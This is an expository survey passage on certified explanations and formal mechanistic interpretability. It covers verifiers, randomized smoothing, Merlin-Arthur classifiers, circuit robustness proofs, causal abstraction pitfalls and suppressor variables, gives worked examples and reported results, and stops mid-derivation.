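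## Certified explanations of inputs, measured on trained networks

Despite the hardness results, software can still prove properties of one trained network at one input, as long as it is allowed to stop sometimes without an answer. Researchers now attach such proofs to explanations in several ways. A verifier can prove that a set of features determines the label. Averaging over random noise can limit how much a label or an explanation changes. Training a classifier against an adversary can yield a bound on how much the features it receives reveal about the label.

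### Checking a whole region at once

A neural network verifier proves statements about all of the infinitely many inputs in a region. To check an explanation, it fixes the values of the features in the set $S$ and lets every other feature change by at most $\epsilon$. If the label is the same throughout this region, $S$ is a sufficient reason within the radius $\epsilon$.

The simplest verifiers replace each free feature with the interval of values it can take, then compute the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the label can't change.

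Intervals are often too wide to give a proof. Suppose the predicted class leads by $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x+0.5$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. Bounding each term separately gives a minimum of $0-1+0.5=-0.5$, although the true lead never falls below 0.5. The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem at $x=0$. For $x\ge 0$ the ReLU returns $x$ and the lead is exactly 0.5, while for $x<0$ it returns 0 and the lead is larger than 0.5. The lead is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

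This procedure is called branch and bound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses a version that also searches for counterexamples as it runs. In the worst case, the number of subproblems doubles with every ReLU the verifier has to split, so in practice the verifier stops at a time limit and may return no answer.

### Abstraction and refinement

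Greedy deletion needs one such check per feature, which means 784 checks for a small image of a handwritten digit. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues make the checks cheaper by running most of them on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly in the region and widen the intervals to cover the error this causes. The small network's output intervals then always contain the original network's output. A proof for the small network therefore holds for the original, but a failed proof settles nothing. The algorithm works as follows:

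1. Fix all features, then try to free one, starting with those to which the output is least sensitive.
2. Build a network with 10% of the original neurons and run the verifier on it.
3. If the proof succeeds, leave the feature free and move on to the next.
4. If it fails, take an input that seems to change the label and run it through the original network. If the label really changes, the feature stays in the explanation.
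5. Otherwise, split some of the merged neurons to get a network with another 10% of the neurons, and try again. At 100% this is the original network.

The paper illustrates this with a toy network that has three hidden neurons. When only the third feature is fixed, the first two neurons stay between 1 and 5 and the third between 5 and 7. Merging all three gives them a common range of 1 to 7. The score of class 1 then lies between 4 and 28, and the score of class 2, the predicted class, lies between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the third feature is sufficient. Merging only the first two neurons narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55, which proves that it is.

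If the verifier settles every check, the result is the same subset-minimal set that greedy deletion finds on the full network. Bassan and colleagues tested both methods on an MNIST digit classifier with seven layers of 200 neurons and on a traffic sign classifier. The mean time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. Stopping early also gives a valid explanation, though a larger one. After 100 seconds, the digit explanations contained 204 of the 784 pixels on average, compared with 409 for ordinary greedy deletion.

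The same experiments also tested anchors, which took about a second or less per image to compute. Only 25% of the anchors for digits and 3% of those for CIFAR-10 photographs were sufficient within the radius. Anchors allow exceptions by design, so these results show how rarely they meet a stricter standard and don't imply that their reported precision was wrong.

The radius strongly affects both the size of an explanation and what its certificate covers. For digits, the mean explanation grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012. For CIFAR-10, the radius was only 0.001 because the network was not very robust. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so the region contains no other 8-bit image and the certificate does not cover any other photograph.

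### Larger networks and unfinished proofs

De Palma and colleagues speed up the search by testing many features at once, reusing earlier splits and starting each search for a counterexample from the previous near miss. These changes cut the mean time per digit from 183 to 21 seconds on a network with 20 ReLUs. The table gives their results for MNIST digits on networks of increasing size.

| ReLUs in the network | Radius | Pixels kept, of 784 | Mean time per image | Images tested |
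|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds | 100 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds | 100 |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes | 3 |

The two larger networks required a new definition of an explanation. Under the usual definition, a pixel stays in the explanation whenever the verifier runs out of time. For the largest network, the verifier spent four hours per image and found no counterexample for any of the 452 pixels in the explanation. Those pixels were sufficient, but the verifier had not shown that any of them was necessary.

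De Palma and colleagues therefore let undecided pixels vary in all later checks, which makes the region larger and counterexamples easier to find. Of the 457 pixels kept, 207 then had a counterexample and 249 remained undecided. A counterexample for one pixel may also change undecided pixels, so it doesn't prove that this pixel is needed once the rest of the explanation is fixed.

Even the largest of these networks is small by current standards, and its developers trained it to be easy to verify. An explanation that keeps more than half of the image is also hard to use, even if its proof is rigorous.

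### Choosing a model that is easier to certify

Another option is to restrict the model. A neural additive model processes each feature with a separate small network and adds up the results. A verifier can compute how much each feature could lower the score within the radius. Suppose the score is 5 and three features could lower it by 1, 2 and 4. Letting the first two vary lowers it by at most 3, so fixing the third is enough. Letting the features with the smallest effects vary first gives the smallest sufficient reason, which is much harder to find for general networks.

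Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the problem becomes as hard as it is for general networks once each component can use several features, even if that number is bounded by a constant. This is because one feature may appear in several components whose worst cases require different values of it. In their example, a free feature adds −2 to one component and 3 to another when its value is 0, and 3 to the first and −2 to the second when its value is 1. The total is always 1, but adding the two worst cases gives −4.

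Adding up the worst cases is still safe, though it may keep too many features. Refaeli and colleagues also give an exact method for models in which the overlapping components form small separate groups. The exact method found smaller explanations on average than greedy deletion on all nine tabular datasets and was faster on seven. On a credit dataset, it kept 31% of the features and took under four minutes, while greedy deletion in its standard order kept 66% and took 51 minutes.

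On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations contained an average of 1.6% of the features, or about half a feature out of 30. For many patients the empty set was sufficient, because no change within the radius of 0.1 could alter the label. This is useful to know about the model's robustness, but it gives a patient no reason for the diagnosis, because sufficiency within a small region doesn't show what would happen outside it.

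### Certified bounds on SHAP scores

Verifiers can also certify attributions. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes lower and upper bounds guaranteed to contain a feature's exact interventional SHAP score. The algorithm divides the sets of other features into groups and bounds the feature's contribution across each group. It then adds up the bounds, weighting each group by its share in the SHAP formula, and splits groups until the lower and upper bounds are close enough.

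For the AND of two fair coins at (1,1), the first feature adds 1/4 without the second and 1/2 with it. A single group gives a score between 1/4 and 1/2. Splitting on whether the second feature is present gives two groups of weight 1/2 each, so the score is exactly 3/8.

For a linear model the bounds meet immediately, because a feature's contribution is the same in every set. For other networks the number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of features. Boetius and colleagues report exact results for search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could handle. Developers can use these results to check sampling methods on neural networks instead of only on trees, but the certificate covers only the calculation of the score.

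### Averaging over random masks

Smoothing only requires running the model many times, rather than analyzing individual neurons, so it can handle much larger networks. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, consider a classifier that receives only the features in an explanation, with all others set to zero. The explanation is stable if revealing more features doesn't change the label.

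To guarantee this, they replace the classifier with a smoothed version. It keeps each visible feature with probability $\lambda$, hides the rest and averages the class scores, which lie between 0 and 1, over the random masks. Revealing $r$ more features affects only those masks that keep at least one of them, which happens with probability at most $\lambda r$. No class score can therefore move by more than $\lambda r$. In the worst case the leading class falls by this much and the runner-up rises by as much, so the label is safe as long as

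$$r<\frac{\text{lead}}{2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1/8$ and a lead of 0.6, the guarantee covers two additional features. Since the lead can't exceed 1, covering ten would require $\lambda$ below 0.05, and the classifier would have to use fewer than 5% of the visible features at a time. Stronger guarantees therefore tend to reduce accuracy. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original one can't rely on it.

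*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, a 2025 successor by Jin, Xue and colleagues, needs no smoothing and estimates the share of possible additions of up to $r$ features that leave the label unchanged. By a standard bound, $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ random additions are enough to estimate it to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. That is 150 additions for $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, regardless of network size or the number of features. But even when the share is high, a single feature can still flip the label. If exactly one of 100 hidden features would do so, revealing one at random leaves the label unchanged 99% of the time.

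### Averaging the explanation over noise

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the attribution map instead of the label. They reduce each map to a yes-or-no mark for every pixel, according to whether it ranks among the most important. They then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and take a majority vote on each pixel. If a pixel gets the same mark with probability at least $p>1/2$, the vote can't change for any image within a Euclidean distance of

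$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. In the least favourable case, a flat boundary separates the copies with one mark from those with the other, and a shift of $R$ towards it reduces the probability from $p$ to exactly 1/2. Because the vote uses a finite sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and the method abstains on pixels without a clear majority.

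With $\sigma=0.15$ and $p=0.75$, the radius is 0.10. A perturbation of that size changes each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level if it is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, or changes one value by about 26 levels if it is concentrated there. The method works with any attribution method, and Anani and colleagues applied it to 12 of them on five ImageNet models. Its main drawback is that every certificate requires many runs of the attribution method.

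However, a stable explanation can be false. A method that ignores the model and marks the central square of every image gets the same votes under any amount of noise. If a classifier returns the same label for all inputs, every set of features is a stable explanation of it.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Verification and smoothing certify explanations of an existing model, whereas Merlin-Arthur classifiers build the explanation into a new one. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. One neural network, Merlin, selects a few features of an input, and a second, Arthur, predicts the label from those features alone.

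If Merlin and Arthur only cooperated, they could develop a code. Merlin might send the top left pixel of every cat photograph and the top right pixel of every dog photograph. Arthur would always be right, although the pixels' values reveal nothing about the animal. A third network, Morgana, therefore selects features to mislead Arthur, whose input doesn't identify the sender. If Arthur relied on the code, Morgana could make it mistake a cat for a dog by sending the top right pixel of a cat photograph. Arthur is allowed to decline to answer.

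*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2026) restates the resulting guarantee for two classes. The guarantee uses two error rates, each measured on the class where it is higher. The completeness error $\varepsilon_c$ is the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to give the right label from Merlin's features. The soundness error $\varepsilon_s$ is the share of inputs for which Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong label. Completeness here is unrelated to the completeness axiom for attributions.

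The guarantee concerns the precision $Q$ of Merlin's features. This is the average probability that another random input with the same selected features also has the same true label. If both error rates are small, $Q$ must be high:

$$Q\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s/B}.$$

Here $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success in finding convincing features with Merlin's. The number $\kappa$ accounts for features that are concentrated in a few inputs of one class but spread over many of the other. Suppose each of 100 cat photographs contains a different one of 100 features, and one of 100 dog photographs contains all of them. Each feature then occurs in one cat and one dog photograph, so it doesn't distinguish the classes. But Morgana can exploit these features in only 1%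 of the dog photographs. In this example $\kappa$ is 100.

On average, Merlin's features carry at least $H-H_b(Q)$ bits of information about the label. $H$ is the uncertainty about the label without any features, and $H_b(Q)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $Q$. With two equally common classes, error rates of 1% and $\kappa/\alpha=1$, the precision is at least 98% and the features carry at least 0.86 of the one bit needed to determine the label. If $\kappa/\alpha$ is 30, these minimums fall to 76% and 0.2 bits. In general, neither $\kappa$ nor $\alpha$ can be estimated from data.

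### Selecting concepts instead of pixels

Merlin-Arthur classifiers that select pixels don't work well on large natural images. Turan and colleagues therefore convert each image into scores for concepts, using an existing model that they leave unchanged. For natural images, Merlin then selects 32 concepts from a fixed vocabulary of words and phrases. Completeness in the table is the percentage of test images that Arthur labels correctly from Merlin's selection, and soundness is the percentage for which Morgana fails to make Arthur choose a wrong label.

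| Dataset | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, concepts | Completeness, pixels | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3, artificial scenes | 98.9 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.3 | 99.99 | 15.3 | 81.5 |
| COCOLogic | 75.4 | 97.9 | 42.6 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet | 67.0 | 99.9 | 35.1 | 76.0 |

The soundness figures look better than they are, partly because declining to answer counts as sound. A classifier that always declined would score 100%. The figures also measure resistance only to the Morgana network that Turan and colleagues trained, and a better search might find more misleading concepts.

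Turan and colleagues treat the theory as motivation and did not calculate the information bound for these experiments. With many classes, they apply it to one class against all others. For a typical ImageNet class, the bound would guarantee nothing. Only one image in 1,000 belongs to the class, so the uncertainty about membership is just 0.011 bits. With an average completeness error of 33%, the formula can guarantee a precision of at most 67%, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.9 bits. Subtracting this from 0.011 bits gives a negative amount of guaranteed information. Precision also depends on other images having exactly the same values for the selected concepts, which almost never happens with continuous scores.

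Even a tight bound would hold only for the distribution its data came from. In one version of CLEVR-Hans3, the training images contain misleading clues, such as grey cubes that appear with a particular class. The concept-based classifier reached 99.4% accuracy on validation images with these clues but 94.2% on test images without them. A grey cube can help predict the label in the training data but be a poor reason for a prediction on other data.

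## Guarantees about circuits and other internal explanations

The certificates in the previous section show which input features or concepts an output depends on, but not how the network computes it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this computation by treating the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as neurons, image filters or attention heads, which move information between the words of a text. A circuit is a part of this graph that supposedly produces some behaviour by itself. For example, a language model that reads "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave the bag to" should continue with "Anna". A circuit for this behaviour might consist of a few attention heads that pick out the name mentioned only once.

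### Patching and the sampled test

Researchers test a circuit by patching, which means overwriting the activations of all components outside it. Zero patching sets these activations to 0, mean patching sets them to their averages over a dataset, and other versions copy them from a run on a different input. The circuit passes if the output stays close to the full network's output on a sample of inputs.

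Passing a patching test on a sample of inputs shows little about inputs outside the sample. Suppose a circuit for the network $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ contains only the first unit. The network and the circuit both return 0.9 at input 0.9, but at 1.1 the network returns 1.6 and the circuit returns 1.1. The result also depends on the value patched into the second unit. If the input stays at 0.9 but the second unit gets the value it has at 1.1, the output rises from 0.9 to 1.4. Zero patching at 0.9 leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who runs only that test will miss both problems.

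Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. They call a circuit $C$ input-robust if

$$\|f_C(z\mid\bar C=\alpha)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ in a region } Z.$$

Here $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit and $\alpha$ is the fixed values given to the components outside the circuit. The region is usually all inputs within a small distance of a few chosen ones. A circuit is patching-robust if, for a fixed input, the bound holds for every $\alpha$ that the outside components take for some input in the region. With a radius of 0.2 around 0.9 and a tolerance $\delta$ of 0.1, the circuit in the example has neither property.

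These conditions compare two networks, but verifiers normally analyse one, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier must prove that their outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. For patching robustness, the full network runs on any input in the region and passes its activations to the components outside the circuit, while the circuit runs on the fixed input.

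### How often sampled circuits hold

Their experiments use the same greedy deletion as for sufficient reasons, but remove network components instead of freeing input features. One version tests the circuit on three images of the same class, and the other proves the bound for the regions around those images. Both use zero patching. The networks classify photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or compute a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet).

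| Task | Components in the network | Mean circuit size, sampled | Mean circuit size, certified | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Search time, sampled | Search time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
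| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the certified circuits hold throughout the region because the search drops a component only after the change passes verification. The more informative result is that the sampled circuits rarely hold, even though adding 2% to 26% more components on average is enough for a guarantee. But the sampled search is a weak baseline because it never tests a perturbed image. A search that also tested a few hundred perturbed copies would still take little computation and might do much better.

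The gap also depends on what counts as agreement. For the digits in the table, the score of the correct class may change by at most 2. When Hadad and colleagues instead required that this class keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits met this requirement. When they required that no class's score change by more than 4, only 6% did. The table's certificate doesn't guarantee that the circuit predicts the same label as the network, because it doesn't limit the scores of the other classes.

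When tested for patching robustness, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero patching held, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean patching. The certified circuits were about as large as the others. On CIFAR-10, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters, which hardly simplifies the network.

These networks are tiny, with at most about 300,000 weights each, judging by their layer sizes. Each certificate covers only three images and the inputs within a small radius of them. For traffic signs, the radius was 0.001, less than one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. When the radius for digits was widened from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to 29 of the 34 neurons.

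### Four grades of minimality

The whole network is always a faithful circuit, so a useful circuit also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality with a toy network of six components. It takes two yes-or-no inputs and combines the components with XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0.$$

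The pairs $v_2,v_3$ and $v_4,v_5$ cancel out, so the network returns $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it returns $x_2$ for all four inputs when the components outside it are set to 0.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ |
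| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2,v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

The locally minimal circuit still contains two unnecessary components, since $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together but not separately. The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$, is also locally minimal, so it doesn't show the difference between the two grades. The full network does, because it is quasi-minimal ($v_1$ cannot be removed) but not locally minimal ($v_6$ can be).

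If greedy search starts with all six components of this network and tries to remove them in order from $v_6$ to $v_1$, it removes only $v_6$ and keeps the other five, although $\{v_1\}$ alone is faithful. This happens because faithfulness is not monotone. For example, adding $v_2$ to $\{v_1\}$ makes the circuit unfaithful.

As with sufficient reasons, greedy search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This is because, under that condition, a component that the search had to keep stays necessary after the search removes others.

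Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotone when a circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust at the same time, provided two conditions hold. The region for patches must contain the region for inputs, and the activations must be closed under concatenation. Closure means that if one input produces certain values in some components and another input produces certain values in others, a single input must produce both sets of values. Intuitively, a component added to the circuit computes a value that the smaller circuit already had to be robust to as a patch.

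Taken literally, closure under concatenation almost never holds in a network with several layers. The first layer's activations determine the second's, so no input can combine the first-layer activations of one image with the second-layer activations of another, unless the second layer is constant throughout the region. One fix is to let every component outside the circuit take any value in the interval that a simple verifier computes for it layer by layer. The argument then holds, because any value the added component could compute lies in its interval. However, circuits must then withstand combinations of activations that no input produces, so they may need to be larger.

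Monotonicity also links circuits to blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. The smallest circuit is then the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set. Sufficient and contrastive reasons overlap in a similar way. Listing only the small blocking sets gives a lower bound on circuit size. In tests on 50 digits, greedy search sometimes found circuits that matched this bound.

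### Why circuit discovery is hard

The long running times have a theoretical explanation, since even checking whether a given circuit matches the full network on all binary inputs is coNP-hard. For any logical formula, there is a network that adds the formula's value, 0 or 1, to the output of some other part. The circuit that leaves out the formula matches this network on all inputs exactly when the formula is never true, and deciding whether a formula is never true is coNP-complete.

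In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of the problem of finding circuits in ordinary feedforward networks and showed that many are intractable. These versions often remain intractable even when some feature of the network or circuit is small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

Quasi-minimal circuits are an exception. If components are removed one at a time in any fixed order, some removal must break faithfulness, because the full network is faithful and the empty circuit is not. Binary search finds such a removal with about 20 checks for a million components, while a greedy pass needs a million. The search is fast only if each check is fast, as it is on a fixed sample of inputs. The toy network also shows that quasi-minimality guarantees little.

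Research on circuits in language models has mostly focused on speed. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the running time of a circuit discovery method grows at most with the square of the number of locations considered in the model. This bound does not show whether the circuit matches the model on untested inputs.

### Many circuits that pass the same test

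A circuit that is provably faithful and subset-minimal may not be the only one. In the toy network above, $\{v_1\}$ is subset-minimal, and so are the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. Some of these five circuits imply that the network uses $x_1$, and others imply that it doesn't.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in a network trained to compute the XOR of two inputs, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, with some activations standing for 0 and others for 1.

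A single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose its activation is $x_1+x_2$, which is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the threshold is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the threshold is between 1 and 2. Both interpretations fit the data, and examining later neurons often doesn't determine which one is correct.

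Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tried two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed and found both, in a total of 159 places. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

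These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a redundant neuron, and a network with spare capacity may really perform the same computation in two places. A test on noisy versions of four inputs is also easy to pass, so robustness proofs would probably eliminate some candidates. But no network had exactly one consistent interpretation. Researchers cannot enumerate the circuits of a large model, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that analysing a language model in different ways can yield different circuits for the same behaviour.

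### Any algorithm can match any network

Researchers who start with an algorithm usually test it by swapping values between two runs. Suppose they hypothesize that the language model first determines whether the giver is the first or second name mentioned, and then returns the other name. They run the model on the sentence above, in which Ben gives the bag, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the giver's position with those from a sentence in which Anna gives it. If the model now answers "Ben", its answer matches the algorithm's. The share of swaps that produce a match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

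A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They train the map to make the swaps succeed. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the theory of causal abstraction behind the test doesn't require linearity.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each output. It also assumes that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

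Roughly, these assumptions allow the map to compute the algorithm itself. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, a sufficiently irregular map can identify the input and compute every variable. After a swap, the map's inverse can send the new coordinates to activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. A perfect score then reflects the map's flexibility and is no evidence of how the network works.

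Sutter and colleagues were able to learn such maps in experiments on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. With nonlinear maps, the swaps succeeded every time even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and during training their accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task.

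However, the nonlinear maps failed on test sentences with names that were not in their training data. This suggests that testing a map on new inputs is one way to detect an empty match, although the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it works on new inputs.

### Restrictions and purposes

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that one cannot say whether a network implements an algorithm without specifying which maps are allowed. They argue that the choice of maps should depend on what the explanation is for, especially on whether it helps predict behaviour in new cases.

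One of their examples shows why even a harmless-looking map can be controversial. An algorithm decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation by checking whether each pair matches and comparing the two results. Another system checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It has no variable for the second pair, but comparing the first pair's result with the final answer recovers that variable, so an invertible map turns one system into the other. Under this map, however, changing the first pair's variable also means changing the rule by which the second system computes its final answer, so it is debatable whether that system implements the algorithm.

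*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses an even stricter restriction, defining representations with linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector and so cannot magnify a faint signal. It also notes that the alignment between a network and a simpler model is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Showing this requires assigning each variable a separate block of the network.

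The problem also arises with linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a network's activations. One distinguishes inputs but doesn't affect the behaviour in question, and the other affects the behaviour but has nothing to do with that distinction.

Suppose one coordinate is −1 for sentences about a man and +1 for sentences about a woman, and the model never uses it. Another coordinate is −0.5 for singular subjects, and the model outputs "are" instead of "is" when this coordinate is positive. A sentence about one man is at (−1, −0.5) and a sentence about one woman is at (1, −0.5). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and replace the man's value along the diagonal with the woman's, the man's sentence moves to (0, 0.5) and the verb changes from "is" to "are". This makes it look as if the model uses the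 subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, although it never uses the gender coordinate.

*Parasite Features* reports that the standard training method found such false features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. High accuracy under interventions is therefore necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient. A complete test would also have to show that the two directions operate independently in the model, which the paper describes as hard to define.

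Whether this matters depends on the purpose, as Méloux and colleagues also suggest. An engineer who only wants to control the verb can use the diagonal direction, because the intervention works, but an auditor who used it to check whether the model relies on gender would reach the wrong conclusion.

### When sparse autoencoders could recover the right directions

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for features without first guessing what those features are. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. A recovery guarantee would give conditions under which the autoencoder's directions are the ones the model combined.

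A search for sparse descriptions is guaranteed to find the features that are present only under some condition. Suppose the list of feature directions contains (1,0), (0,1) and the diagonal between them. If the model adds the first two, the result is (1,1), and the sparsest description of this vector uses only the diagonal. Even a perfect search would then report one feature that is absent and miss two that are present.

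A classical theorem, which Donoho and Elad proved in 2003, excludes such cases when the directions are different enough. If the cosine between any two of them is at most $\mu$ in absolute value, a sum of $k$ directions is the unique sparsest description whenever

$$k<\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\frac1\mu\Bigr).$$

To see why, suppose two different descriptions used at most $k$ directions each. Subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero. The largest term would have to cancel against at most $2k-1$ others, each of which overlaps it by at most $\mu$, so $(2k-1)\mu$ would have to be at least 1. This guarantees a unique description for up to five active features when $\mu=0.1$, but for only one in the example, where $\mu$ is 0.71.

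The theorem covers only part of what a sparse autoencoder has to do. It assumes that the directions are already known and that activations are exact sums of them, whereas an autoencoder has to learn the directions from noisy data, and its encoder may miss the sparsest description. Even perfect recovery would show only that a direction is present in the activations, not that the model uses it, since the unused gender coordinate is also present.

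### Judging an explanation by the proof it shortens

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) assess an explanation by how much it helps to prove that a model is accurate, rather than searching for a single correct explanation.

An explanation of a model is good if it permits a short proof that the model has high accuracy. Suppose a small transformer reads four numbers between 1 and 64 and should return the largest. Running it on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million, proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. If the explanation is that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it, a shorter proof can check how much more the model attends to the larger number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs, and whether it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. The proof must assume the worst case for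 whatever the explanation leaves out, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was many small errors with no recognisable pattern. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which these errors all add up, although in practice they mostly cancel.

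In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful bound, which is evidence against them that a sampled test might not have revealed.

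A compact proof guarantees the model's accuracy, but not that the explanation used to build the proof is true. Two different explanations could lead to equally short proofs, and if a model computes the same thing in two places, a proof may be based on either. The method also needs a precise definition of correct behaviour, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most of what people ask a language model to do.

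## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

Researchers can test an explanation method against a known answer if they choose that answer first. Some generate data in which only certain features carry information about the target, or plant a shape or a watermark at a known place in an image. Others build a network to run a given algorithm, so they already know its circuit. These experiments still need a definition of the right answer, and researchers disagree about that even for a model with two features.

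### A feature that helps without being informative

Let the target $z$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $\eta$ be noise that is also +1 or −1, independently of $z$. A model sees two features:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta.$$

The first feature, $x_1$, is 2, 0 or −2. Half the time it is 0 and gives no information about the target $z$, so a model that uses only $x_1$ is right 75% of the time. The second feature, $x_2$, is independent of $z$, so a model that uses only $x_2$ can do no better than guess. But $x_1-x_2$ always equals $z$, so the best model gives $x_2$ a weight of −1.

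Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, meaning a feature that is independent of the target but that a good model still uses to cancel noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what common methods return when the noise is Gaussian. If it has standard deviation $s_1$ in the first feature and $s_2$ in the second, with correlation $c$, the weights of the best linear classifier satisfy

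$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

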